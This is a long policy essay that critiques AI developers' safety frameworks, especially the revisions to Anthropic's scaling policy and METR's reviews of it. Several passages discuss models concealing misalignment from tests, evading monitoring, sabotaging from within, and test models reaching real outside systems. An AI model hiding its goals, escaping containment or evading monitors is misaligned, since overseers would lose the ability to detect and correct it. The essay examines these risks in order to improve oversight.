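A developer that relies on capability thresholds still makes an implicit judgment about probability. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of MIRI, reviews the policies that five companies had published by early 2025. None of the policies provided for estimating probabilities. The researchers argue that a developer should estimate the chance that it failed to anticipate a dangerous ability, that its tests missed one, and that it can't provide adequate safeguards, as well as the overall risk that remains.

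A capability threshold puts no known limit on risk unless the company states how often its tests miss dangerous abilities. Suppose tests find no sign of a dangerous ability in a model, but there is a 10% chance that the model has it anyway. Suppose also that a model with the ability would have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The model then carries a yearly risk of at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the most lenient limit in the table, although the company can truthfully report that its tests found nothing.

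Some criticism goes further than the evidence. Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid such estimates because honest ones would expose scaling as reckless, but a company might also avoid them because it thinks the numbers would be meaningless. They cite NASA as an organization that publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. Yet Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Publishing the number did not protect anyone, but it let Feynman check the number against the engineers' estimates and show that it was absurd, which outsiders could not have done with a statement that the risk was acceptable.

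Anthropic's 2026 policy addresses part of the criticism by requiring its risk reports to analyze the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. The other companies could start by studying the chance that their tests miss an ability. This is easier to study than the chance of a catastrophe, because a company can hide known abilities in a model and see whether its testers find them.

### A safety argument that stands alone

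The most flexible absolute limit is a requirement to show that a model is safe. Engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's 2023 policy proposed something similar for its more dangerous future models. The company would have to make an "affirmative case" that a model would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe by itself, and finding no sign of danger would not be enough.

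This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. It can also cover dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the capability thresholds. But it needs a competent reader who is willing to reject the argument, and it may not yet be possible to meet. Anderson-Samways and colleagues thought the case Anthropic described might be close to impossible to make without better methods of detecting deception. If so, the requirement would amount to a halt, and the pressure to accept a weaker argument would be intense.

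Developers can also claim more in such arguments than they establish. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic called for a compelling case that no unexamined danger posed a substantial risk, but set aside highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues point out that a poorly understood danger can't be assumed to be small.

A safety case can rest on past success, as happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Engineers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork confirming what they already believed, and it missed the danger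 that probably destroyed the aircraft.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by starting from its last accepted safety case and changing the model's name and test scores. An auditor can check for this by striking out every claim that depends on an earlier model having caused no harm and asking whether the conclusion still follows. The developer can still use some evidence from earlier models. For example, thousands of attempts to break a safeguard on last year's model are useful evidence about the safeguard, provided the developer also shows why the new model could not defeat it.

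### A rule that limits both the total and each step

Regulators can limit both total risk and each increase in it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this when the operator of a nuclear plant asks to change something the NRC has already approved, such as testing a pump less often. Each change may add very little risk, but a plant can make many of them over its life. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, the NRC therefore assesses the size of the increase and the plant's total risk together. The main measure is the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

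| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it even without a calculation of the total, unless the total may be well above 1 in 10,000 |
| From 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A parallel set of limits, each ten times stricter, covers a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate.

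Suppose a plant's yearly chance of core damage is 70 in a million, and its operator proposes a series of changes that each add 9 in a million. The first three bring the total to 97 in a million. The fourth would bring it to 106, above the ceiling of 100, so the NRC would not normally consider that change. A test that allowed each change to add up to 15% of the current risk would pass all four and any later changes of the same size.

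Under the rule for very small changes, fifty changes that each add 0.9 in a million would together add 45 in a million, and none of them would require a calculation of the total. The guide therefore calls for operators to track the cumulative effect of changes, including the smallest. Even when the estimated risk is low, it also requires the plant to keep several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and the operator to monitor how each change works out.

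AI developers could not copy these figures with any confidence. Nuclear engineers base their estimates partly on the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, which have long service records. Changing one of these parts leaves most of the plant as it was, but a new AI model may differ from the last one throughout. Nuclear risk assessments also usually leave out sabotage, whereas deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of AI. Finally, the largest step the scheme permits is a tenth of the ceiling, and analysts could not reliably detect a step of that size if their estimate of AI risk could be wrong by a factor of 32, as in the five-stage example.

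The structure would still work for things that developers can measure. In the earlier invented test, 4% of novices completed a dangerous laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021. A developer could set a ceiling of 10% for any model with its safeguards on, allow each new model to add at most 2 percentage points, and record the total increase since 2021. If four models in a row each added 1.5 points, the fourth would reach the ceiling, and a fifth with the same increase would exceed it despite staying within the 2-point limit. These rules would prevent the developer from reaching 25% through a series of individually acceptable increases, and would retain the precision of comparing successive models. They would not show whether 10% is tolerable, and they cover only one danger.

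### Limits on the rate of progress

A rate limit restricts how much capability or risk may rise in a given period, regardless of how many models a developer releases. It doesn't limit the total, because each period starts from where the last one ended. A limit of threefold growth in effective compute per year would allow a 243-fold increase in five years.

A fixed ceiling on raw computation can turn into this kind of rule. Once a developer's training runs reach the ceiling, they can't get larger, but its algorithms continue to improve. If the algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the developer's effective compute also triples each year. The ceiling then only slows the increase in models' capabilities, though legislators may believe they have capped it.

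Slowing down can still be worthwhile if people use the time well. Suppose more capable models would raise risk by 50% a year, while better safeguards cut it by a third each year. Risk then stays level. If safeguards cut it by only a quarter each year, risk grows by 12.5% a year and doubles in about six years. The right speed therefore depends on how quickly safeguards improve, which a fixed annual limit does not take into account.

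Recent calls for "pacing" recognize this to varying degrees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already proposed mandatory testing (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026) when he argued in September 2026 that the industry must slow the improvement of its models. He reportedly meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm that developers had done so (Constantin, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, 2026). On that reading, the pace depends on evidence of safety. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. That level becomes a lasting limit only if the rule also states what developers must show before they cross it. If the rule gives only a date, developers may cross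 on that date whether or not the safeguards are ready.

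## Testing whether a new model is still below a limit

If the pace of scaling is to depend on evidence of safety, someone has to collect that evidence for each new model. An absolute limit doesn't specify when to check a model or what would show that it is still below the limit. Developers decide both largely by looking at their earlier models, so the evidence can depend on a comparison with those models even though the limit doesn't. Most of the examples here come from Anthropic, because it publishes its old policies and, since 2026, long reports on the risks of its models.

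### When a review is due

Anthropic has changed both what prompts a review and what it measures the new model against.

| Policy | What prompts a review | Reference point | When it resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | Last round of tests | At every round of tests |
| 2025 (six months since 2024) | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of other improvements | Last model to get a full assessment | At every full assessment |
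| 2026 | Release of a "significantly more capable" model | All models whose risks Anthropic has analyzed publicly | When Anthropic publishes an analysis of a more capable model |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment only if a quick preliminary assessment found a model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed comprehensively. A model that had only a preliminary assessment did not become the new baseline, so small increases still added up. Anthropic used a six-month interval to account for improvements in fine-tuning and prompting because it had no good way to measure their effect. If research speeds up, more will change between reviews.

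Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the company decide, without a numerical threshold, whether a newly released model is significantly more capable than every model it has already analyzed. One strength of this rule is that releasing a weaker model can't lower the reference point. But any public analysis can raise it, including one in a system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model's tests and safeguards. The policy also suggests that the new analysis might cover how the model changes earlier analyses. A series of models could therefore each get a short analysis that amends the one before it. The main protection against this is the full Risk Report that Anthropic must produce every three to six months, which must assess the absolute risk that remains.

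If the company determines that a model only staff use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days run from that determination, not from the model's first use.

A moving trigger is harmless if reviewers check each model against a fixed limit, because the trigger then only determines when they do so. The danger is that they will reuse their conclusion about an earlier model. A pilot report by Anthropic (2025) handled this well. It focused on Claude Opus 4 and stated the conditions under which its analysis would also cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic also left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's deployment, since a new model would have no such evidence.

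### The sixfold buffer

A review can also come too late, so the 2023 policy included a buffer, with a warning due at one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. If the dangerous level is L, a model that tests just under L/6 is due for its next tests after a fourfold rise, at about 4 × L/6, or 0.67L. Effective compute could then grow by another half before reaching L, which leaves some time to finish the tests while training continues. Without a buffer, a model that tested just below L could reach almost 4L before its next test.

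To build such a test, a developer has to know what a model with six times the effective compute will be able to do. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It could not make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

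In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have made it underestimate the models substantially. Still, a test that understates a model's ability uses up part of the buffer without anyone noticing.

The 2025 policy replaced the buffer with a requirement that staff show a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. Staff also had to make an informal forecast of how much its scores would rise before the next round through further training and better prompting. If they could not make the case, the company would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. When a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold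 increase. Smaller increases near the limit are sensible, but the policy left them to the officer's discretion.

Dropping the sixfold figure was honest, because nobody could measure it, but the judgment that replaced it is harder to audit. An auditor can compare each forecast with the next round's results. If the forecasts are repeatedly too low, the company's extrapolation is failing.

### When tests no longer rule anything out

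A test can show that a model is below a threshold only if a model at the threshold would do better on it. The approach that takes the least work is to test for an easier ability. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could conclude that a model was below its thresholds for automated AI research by showing that the model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that fails such a test is below the threshold, regardless of how earlier models did. Once models pass it, the company has to test for the threshold itself, and "can replace an entry-level researcher" is much harder to turn into a test.

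By the time of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic admitted that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the company's tests of autonomy were saturated, and its conclusion about Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Their opinion is useful because they know the work and can notice failings that no standard test covers. But the sample is small, they work for the company that wants to proceed, and people who use every new model probably judge it partly against the one they used last month, so when asked whether a model is below a fixed limit, they can easily answer by how much it has improved.

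In addition to the survey, the company committed when it launched Opus 4.5 to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. Because Opus 4.5 is a fixed reference, the company can't avoid the requirement by improving its models in many small steps. The reports themselves still rely partly on experience with earlier models. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 begins its case with prior expectations, and the first reason it gives for them is experience with prior models. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* starts its section on sabotage the same way.

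By August 2026 Anthropic also had a harder test, CoBench, in which a model must find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company left out problems that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could solve reliably. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

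Filtering out easy problems keeps a test useful, but it can also make a model look safer. Suppose CoBench had 100 problems, and Anthropic removed 40 that Model 2 always solves. Model 2 would then solve about 23 of the remaining 60, and its score would fall from 63% to 38%, much further from the 85% mark, even though the model hadn't changed. Anyone who replaces a saturated test therefore needs to run the old model on the new test and reset the threshold based on what it is supposed to represent.

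Even people with good access can disagree about judgments like these. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI handled similar uncertainty about Astra more safely by tightening controls before it had a final answer, though its published findings on the model's behavior relied mostly on comparison with the previous model. One of Anthropic's system cards likewise has a section on how its biology results affect the analysis in the latest Risk Report. Google DeepMind offers less to compare. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, finds no substantive analysis of loss-of-control risk in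 the Gemini 3.1 system card, whereas a comparison with earlier models at least gives outsiders an argument to criticize.

### Inferring safety from earlier models

For some dangers, no test score would be conclusive. For example, a model might have harmful goals and hide them during tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses this possibility as "unknown severe pervasive misalignment". Misalignment here roughly means that a model's internal reasoning is unethical, illegal or contrary to what its developer intends. It is pervasive if it occurs across a broad range of situations, and severe if it could contribute to one of the catastrophes the report considers.

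Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is very unlikely in its newest models, Mythos 5 and Model 2. Part of its case is an inference from their predecessors:

1. Earlier models were poor at hiding what they were doing, so staff would have seen signs of severe, pervasive misalignment.
2. Staff saw no such signs.
3. Anthropic trained the new models in similar ways, so they probably resemble the earlier ones.

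Besides comparing the new models with earlier ones, Anthropic deliberately trained misaligned models to see how easily misalignment arises, examined the new models' training for likely causes, and tested the new models' behavior directly. The comparison with earlier models and the direct tests are the stronger evidence. In the report, Anthropic treats these two as making hidden misalignment "unlikely" and the other two as making it only "somewhat unlikely".

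These two supports are not independent, because both depend on models being bad at concealment. Suppose each would miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. Both would miss it only 4% of the time if their misses were unrelated, but 20% of the time if any model that could fool one could also fool the other. Mowshowitz notes that the report acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if models had strong hidden abilities.

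Incidents discovered in 2026 cast doubt on the first premise. In July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had gained access to real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed some transcripts. In August, the company found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts. It had occurred in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Between that incident and its discovery, Anthropic published reports that cited its experience with prior models as reassurance.

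The episode shows that a warning sign can go unnoticed in Anthropic's own records for seven months, and Mowshowitz reasonably asks how sure the company can be that it would notice another one. It does not show that a model had hidden goals, since the models had been led to believe that their targets were simulated. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

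Whether monitoring detects a problem depends on how often the problem occurs. Suppose monitoring catches only 5% of incidents. If a model misbehaves 100 times, the chance of catching it at least once is more than 99%. If it misbehaves three times, the chance is about 14%. So a poor monitor can support the claim that misbehavior is not pervasive, but it provides little evidence about rare misbehavior at moments that matter. Anthropic is therefore less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. Even the 99% figure holds only if the misses are random. If a model can work out which activity nobody monitors, repeated misbehavior there may not raise its chance of being caught.

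Outside review has so far been of limited help with these premises. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it had no separate evidence about what Anthropic's monitoring would have caught.

The third premise, that new models resemble old ones, weakens as the steps between models get larger. Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Mythos Preview, which was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier releases had been of their predecessors. Anthropic therefore rightly gave what it called its continuity argument less weight, while still counting it as some evidence. By August, however, Mythos Preview was itself an earlier model. Although it had been the largest jump so far, a few months of its use now counted as experience supporting Model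 2, which was a smaller step beyond it.

Anthropic's reasoning differs somewhat from NASA's "within experience base" because Anthropic explains why trouble would have been visible, and outsiders can test that explanation. But a clean record is only as informative as the monitoring behind it, so if the monitoring misses a kind of misbehavior that all the models share, more clean records add almost no information.

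Even an accurate comparison of behavior can mislead, because a model that behaves better than the last one can still pose more risk. The April update found Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, but also rated it riskier than any earlier model because it was more capable and worked more autonomously.

The August report includes the caveat that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic also raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz would have leaned towards "medium".

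### The case for small steps

If the inference from earlier models is weaker after a large jump in scale, a developer has a reason to scale in small increments. On this view, doing so is itself a safety practice. Models close in scale resemble each other, so a developer can predict the next one more accurately, and any surprise should be smaller.

When ability grows smoothly, shorter steps between tests make predictions more accurate. Let f(x) be a model's score on a dangerous task after x doublings of effective compute. If a developer tests every h doublings and predicts the next score by extending a straight line through the last two, the error will be about f″(x) × h², where f″ measures how sharply the curve bends. Halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter. In an invented example where the true score is 2x², the error is 4h².

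| Size of step | Last two scores | Forecast at six doublings | Actual score | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two doublings | 8 and 32 | 56 | 72 | 16 points |
| One doubling | 32 and 50 | 68 | 72 | 4 points |

Now suppose the ability also jumps by 20 points somewhere between the fifth and sixth doublings. The surprises become 36 and 24 points, so the shorter step helps much less. With the shorter step, the developer still knows that the jump happened within the last doubling and has a recent, weaker model to return to. But this helps only if the developer tests the new model before relying on it and is willing to go back.

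Developers can take small steps in how they use a model as well as in how they train it. Anthropic first deployed Model 2 internally on a limited basis, in places with better controls. According to Mowshowitz, most or all of the evidence for approving a model's first internal use comes from older checkpoints, which are versions saved earlier in training. The company is then extrapolating from one version of a model to the next, which is probably the safest kind of extrapolation as long as training doesn't change much near the end.

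Whether a step is small depends on what one measures. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of capability, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On CoBench it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A developer that looked only at the general index would have called this a minor update. Behavior can also change a lot after a small increase in effective compute. Anthropic warned in its April update that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, so the update's findings do not necessarily apply even to similar models. This warning is in some tension with the continuity argument. The best way to reconcile the two is to compare how the company trained each model as well as how capable each one is.

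Extrapolation is hardest when a model conceals how it would behave. Mowshowitz argues that a model able to foresee the consequences of getting caught might behave well until it expected to succeed, perhaps long after it had gained the ability to cause harm. Its test results would look smooth until the change, and shorter steps would not improve the forecast. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle hide this way for many months after release, but considers this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6 because it would expect intermediate failures to have revealed the risk first.

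This reply is also the best argument for small steps. If models improve gradually, some should be inclined to hide misbehavior before they are good at it, and they would get caught. A developer that takes too large a step might skip that stage and go from models with nothing to hide to one that hides its misbehavior well. Small steps make the stage harder to miss, but someone still has to recognize a clumsy attempt at hiding as a warning and stop.

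Small steps also have a drawback, because more steps mean more approvals, and each model looks safer when compared with the one before it. A developer can take small steps without drifting if it judges every model against the same absolute limit. Before each step, it should also write down what score it expects and how large a surprise would make it halt. Anthropic's informal forecasts covered the expected score, but its 2025 policy set no consequence for a wrong forecast.

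## Auditing the history of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

A limit can stop a series of small steps only if it stays the same from one model to the next. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a useful case to check because the company publishes its old policies and explains most of its changes. Companies that revise their limits without announcing it avoid this scrutiny, so a long list of public changes is not evidence that Anthropic has drifted further than its rivals.

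Automated AI research is a special concern because it could speed up the arrival of every other dangerous ability. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic said that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, which then help even more.

In the table, the "bar" is the level of capability a model must reach before the rule applies. Raising the bar loosens the policy, because models can then do more without triggering the rule.

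| Version | What counted as reaching the threshold | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A 50% success rate on a set of self-replication tasks | First version |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Automating the work of an entry-level researcher, or causing "dramatic acceleration" in scaling; replication becomes a checkpoint | Raised for replication, new limit for research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds | Clarified |
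| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Raised, because the entry-level threshold disappeared |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubling the pace expected without AI's help | Could go either way |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace without AI's help | Raised |

### From self-replication to research

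In 2023, Anthropic's autonomy threshold concerned a model's ability to replicate itself, not its ability to do AI research. Anthropic (2023) promised to strengthen security before training any model that reached the threshold, and to pause scaling if its safety measures could not keep up.

In its 2024 compliance review, Anthropic disclosed that testers had replaced the placeholder tasks specified in its policy without a policy update, which on one reading they needed first. The company thought the new tests better reflected the intended difficulty, tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The October 2024 policy then made the ability to do a wide range of such software tasks only a checkpoint.

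Anthropic defended the demotion by describing the original limit as an attempt to set some threshold while it learned more about the threats. A company should expect to revise a provisional threshold, and Anderson-Samways and colleagues also had doubts about this one. But the changelog gives no new finding to support Anthropic's new conclusion that the ability did not warrant stronger safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the company had learned something or had become more tolerant of risk.

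The same 2024 revision that loosened one limit also added the research threshold. A model would reach it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic said it was worried that AI progress might outpace its ability to evaluate the risks. A model that reached the threshold would need at least the company's ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect models from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic also expected to require a strong argument about the risk of models pursuing goals of their own.

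Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the two halves of the research threshold into separate thresholds and gave more detail on the safeguards for each. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it mostly was. A model that can do a junior researcher's job is much less dangerous than one that dramatically speeds up the whole company, so it made little sense to treat them alike.

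In the same revision, though, Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It argued that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. For the research threshold, Anthropic argued that the main danger was AI sabotaging the company from within, not someone stealing the model. That argument is reasonable, but anyone who compared only the wording of the thresholds would have missed the change in the protection they required.

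### The threshold that disappeared

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that threshold and kept only the one for AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic's working test would be whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

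The timing looks bad, but Anthropic was rewriting the entire policy and had presumably started long before February 10. Part of the old requirement also survived. Under the 2025 policy, once a model reached the entry-level threshold, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Version 3.0 calls for a similar argument once a company relies heavily on AI systems that have extensive access and could plausibly commit serious sabotage. A model can meet that condition without matching a junior researcher, so the argument may be due earlier than before. However, it is now a recommendation for the whole industry that Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee.

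On balance, version 3.0 raised the threshold. It left no threshold for research ability between a model that helps with code and one that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic conceded in the policy that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds. That sentence was still in the policy in July, and Anthropic had not added any.

The burden of proof also changed. The 2024 and 2025 policies treated a model as over a threshold unless staff could show otherwise. Under the 2026 versions, a model is over the threshold when Anthropic determines that it is. Unclear evidence therefore led to stronger safeguards under the old rule but has no effect under the new one. The risk reports that Anthropic must now publish every few months partly compensate for this, because the company has to explain its reasoning even for models it considers below the threshold.

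In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that the February report did not adequately support Anthropic's judgment about automated research. It thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its size, its framing and people's difficulty giving calibrated answers. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it could do all of it. By then, Anthropic had rewritten the threshold to give such acceleration more attention.

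### Double the pace, compared with what

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2, gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is if the pace of AI progress doubles and it is plausible that automation is substantially responsible.

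Anthropic made the change because readers had found the February wording ambiguous. "Two years of progress in one" could have meant doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic meant doubling the pace of progress itself. The two differ because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for experiments and compete for chips. In the policy's example, effective compute rises ninefold in a normal year, so two years of progress in one would be a rise of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

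Anthropic said on its website that the April edits did not significantly change the substance of the policy. It was more candid in the policy's changelog, which mentions "some substantive changes" to how Anthropic defines the threshold. The most important was a new reference point. Version 3.0 compared progress with a fixed period, 2018 to 2024, whereas Version 3.1 compares it with the pace Anthropic would expect today if AI were not contributing significantly to research. Nobody can observe that pace, so it has to be estimated. The threshold rises if bigger budgets would have sped up progress anyway, and falls if human researchers are running out of ideas.

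Version 3.4, in July, added a second comparison. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the expected pace and the fastest pace that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. The doubling must also make further acceleration likely, whereas in April it was enough that further acceleration could follow.

Anthropic explained that people had asked about a case where AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress is flat or slowing. Suppose the fastest past pace was 1, human-led progress has since slowed to 0.5, and AI brings the total up to 1.1. Progress is then 2.2 times as fast as expected without AI, which would satisfy the April comparison, but only 1.1 times as fast as the old record, which fails the July one. Anthropic decided that such a case should not count. A good argument for this is that the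 rest of society would have about as much time to adapt as before. But the July revision still made the threshold harder to meet, because it added a second condition.

### Fixed and moving references for pace

Neither version compares this year's pace with last year's. An invented example shows why that matters.

| Year | Pace of progress | Compared with year 1 | Compared with the previous year |
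|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the third year, models are still improving twice as fast as they did in the first, and safety researchers still have half as long to prepare for each advance. The ratio stays at 2 when measured against the first year but falls to 1 when measured against the previous year, which makes the acceleration seem to have disappeared. A year-over-year comparison would also miss a gradual rise. If the pace grows by 30% a year, it reaches 2.2 times the original in the fourth year, but no year is more than 1.3 times as fast as the one before.

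The July wording partly undoes this advantage by requiring that further acceleration be likely. In year 3 of the example, the pace has stopped rising, so a company could argue that the trend now points to a steady pace and the threshold is not met, even though progress remains twice as fast as before. Anthropic may not intend this reading, since its explanation dealt with cases where the overall pace had never risen, but the wording allows it.

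The fixed reference can also move if Anthropic changes its view of which past progress owed little to AI. Suppose the pace of progress is 1, 1.8 and 3 in three successive years. If Anthropic credits the second year's rise to AI, the reference stays at 1 and the third year is three times as fast as the reference. If it credits the rise to its staff, the reference becomes 1.8 and the third year is 1.67 times as fast, which does not meet the threshold.

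Anthropic faced a question of this kind in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the company's trend line. Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the trend broke at Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 if it broke at Opus 4.6. The second estimate depends on a jump over about two months, so it is a poor guide to any lasting pace. Anthropic attributed the jump to specific human advances made without meaningful help from the models of the time, according to a passage reposted by the forum user andsoitis. It also promised to keep watching the trend.

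That explanation may well be right, but it also has two advantages for a company that wants to continue. It means that the threshold is not met now, and if the faster pace lasts for three generations of models, it can become the new reference pace that AI has to double. Anthropic could prevent that shift by publishing the reference pace as a number, with the period it comes from, and not changing either.

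### Measuring the pace

Anthropic measures the pace of progress in points gained per year on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into a single scale. This has an advantage over asking staff how much faster they work, since their estimates may be too high. In one system card, heavy users estimated their own speed-up at a median of two times and a mean above three. Commenters in a LessWrong thread started by wunan doubted those figures because METR had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

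The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use. METR takes no payment for such work, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

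| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| METR, November 2026: Anthropic's index since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
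| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Almost all of these ranges include the threshold of 2. A value of 1.1 would mean that hardly anything has changed since 2025, and a value of 2.9 would mean that Anthropic passed the doubling some time ago. More careful statistics would not settle which value is right, because much of the spread comes from reasonable disagreements about method.

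The lower figure of 1.4 is the best reason for doubt. METR offered two explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that part of the apparent speed-up comes from an error in the starting point. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make comparing their scores misleading. The first explanation would be a problem for any test with a fixed reference, because an error in measuring the reference affects every later result. The drug simulations by Everson-Stewart and Emerson had the same weakness when the first trial overestimated the first drug's effect.

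An outsider working from public information would probably have underestimated the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the results from released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. Once METR added Anthropic's recent internal models, that explanation no longer fitted the data, and the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

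The policy also requires a judgment about what caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR's guess comfortably meets Anthropic's low standard, which requires only that it be plausible that automation is substantially responsible.

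Outsiders can't check most of this. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern when research might accelerate a race. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR about whether Anthropic has reached its own limit. To METR's credit, it listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

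All the estimates also concern well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. AI may be speeding up less in messier work, such as choosing which research questions to pursue, but the index can't show whether it is.

### Whether Anthropic had reached the threshold

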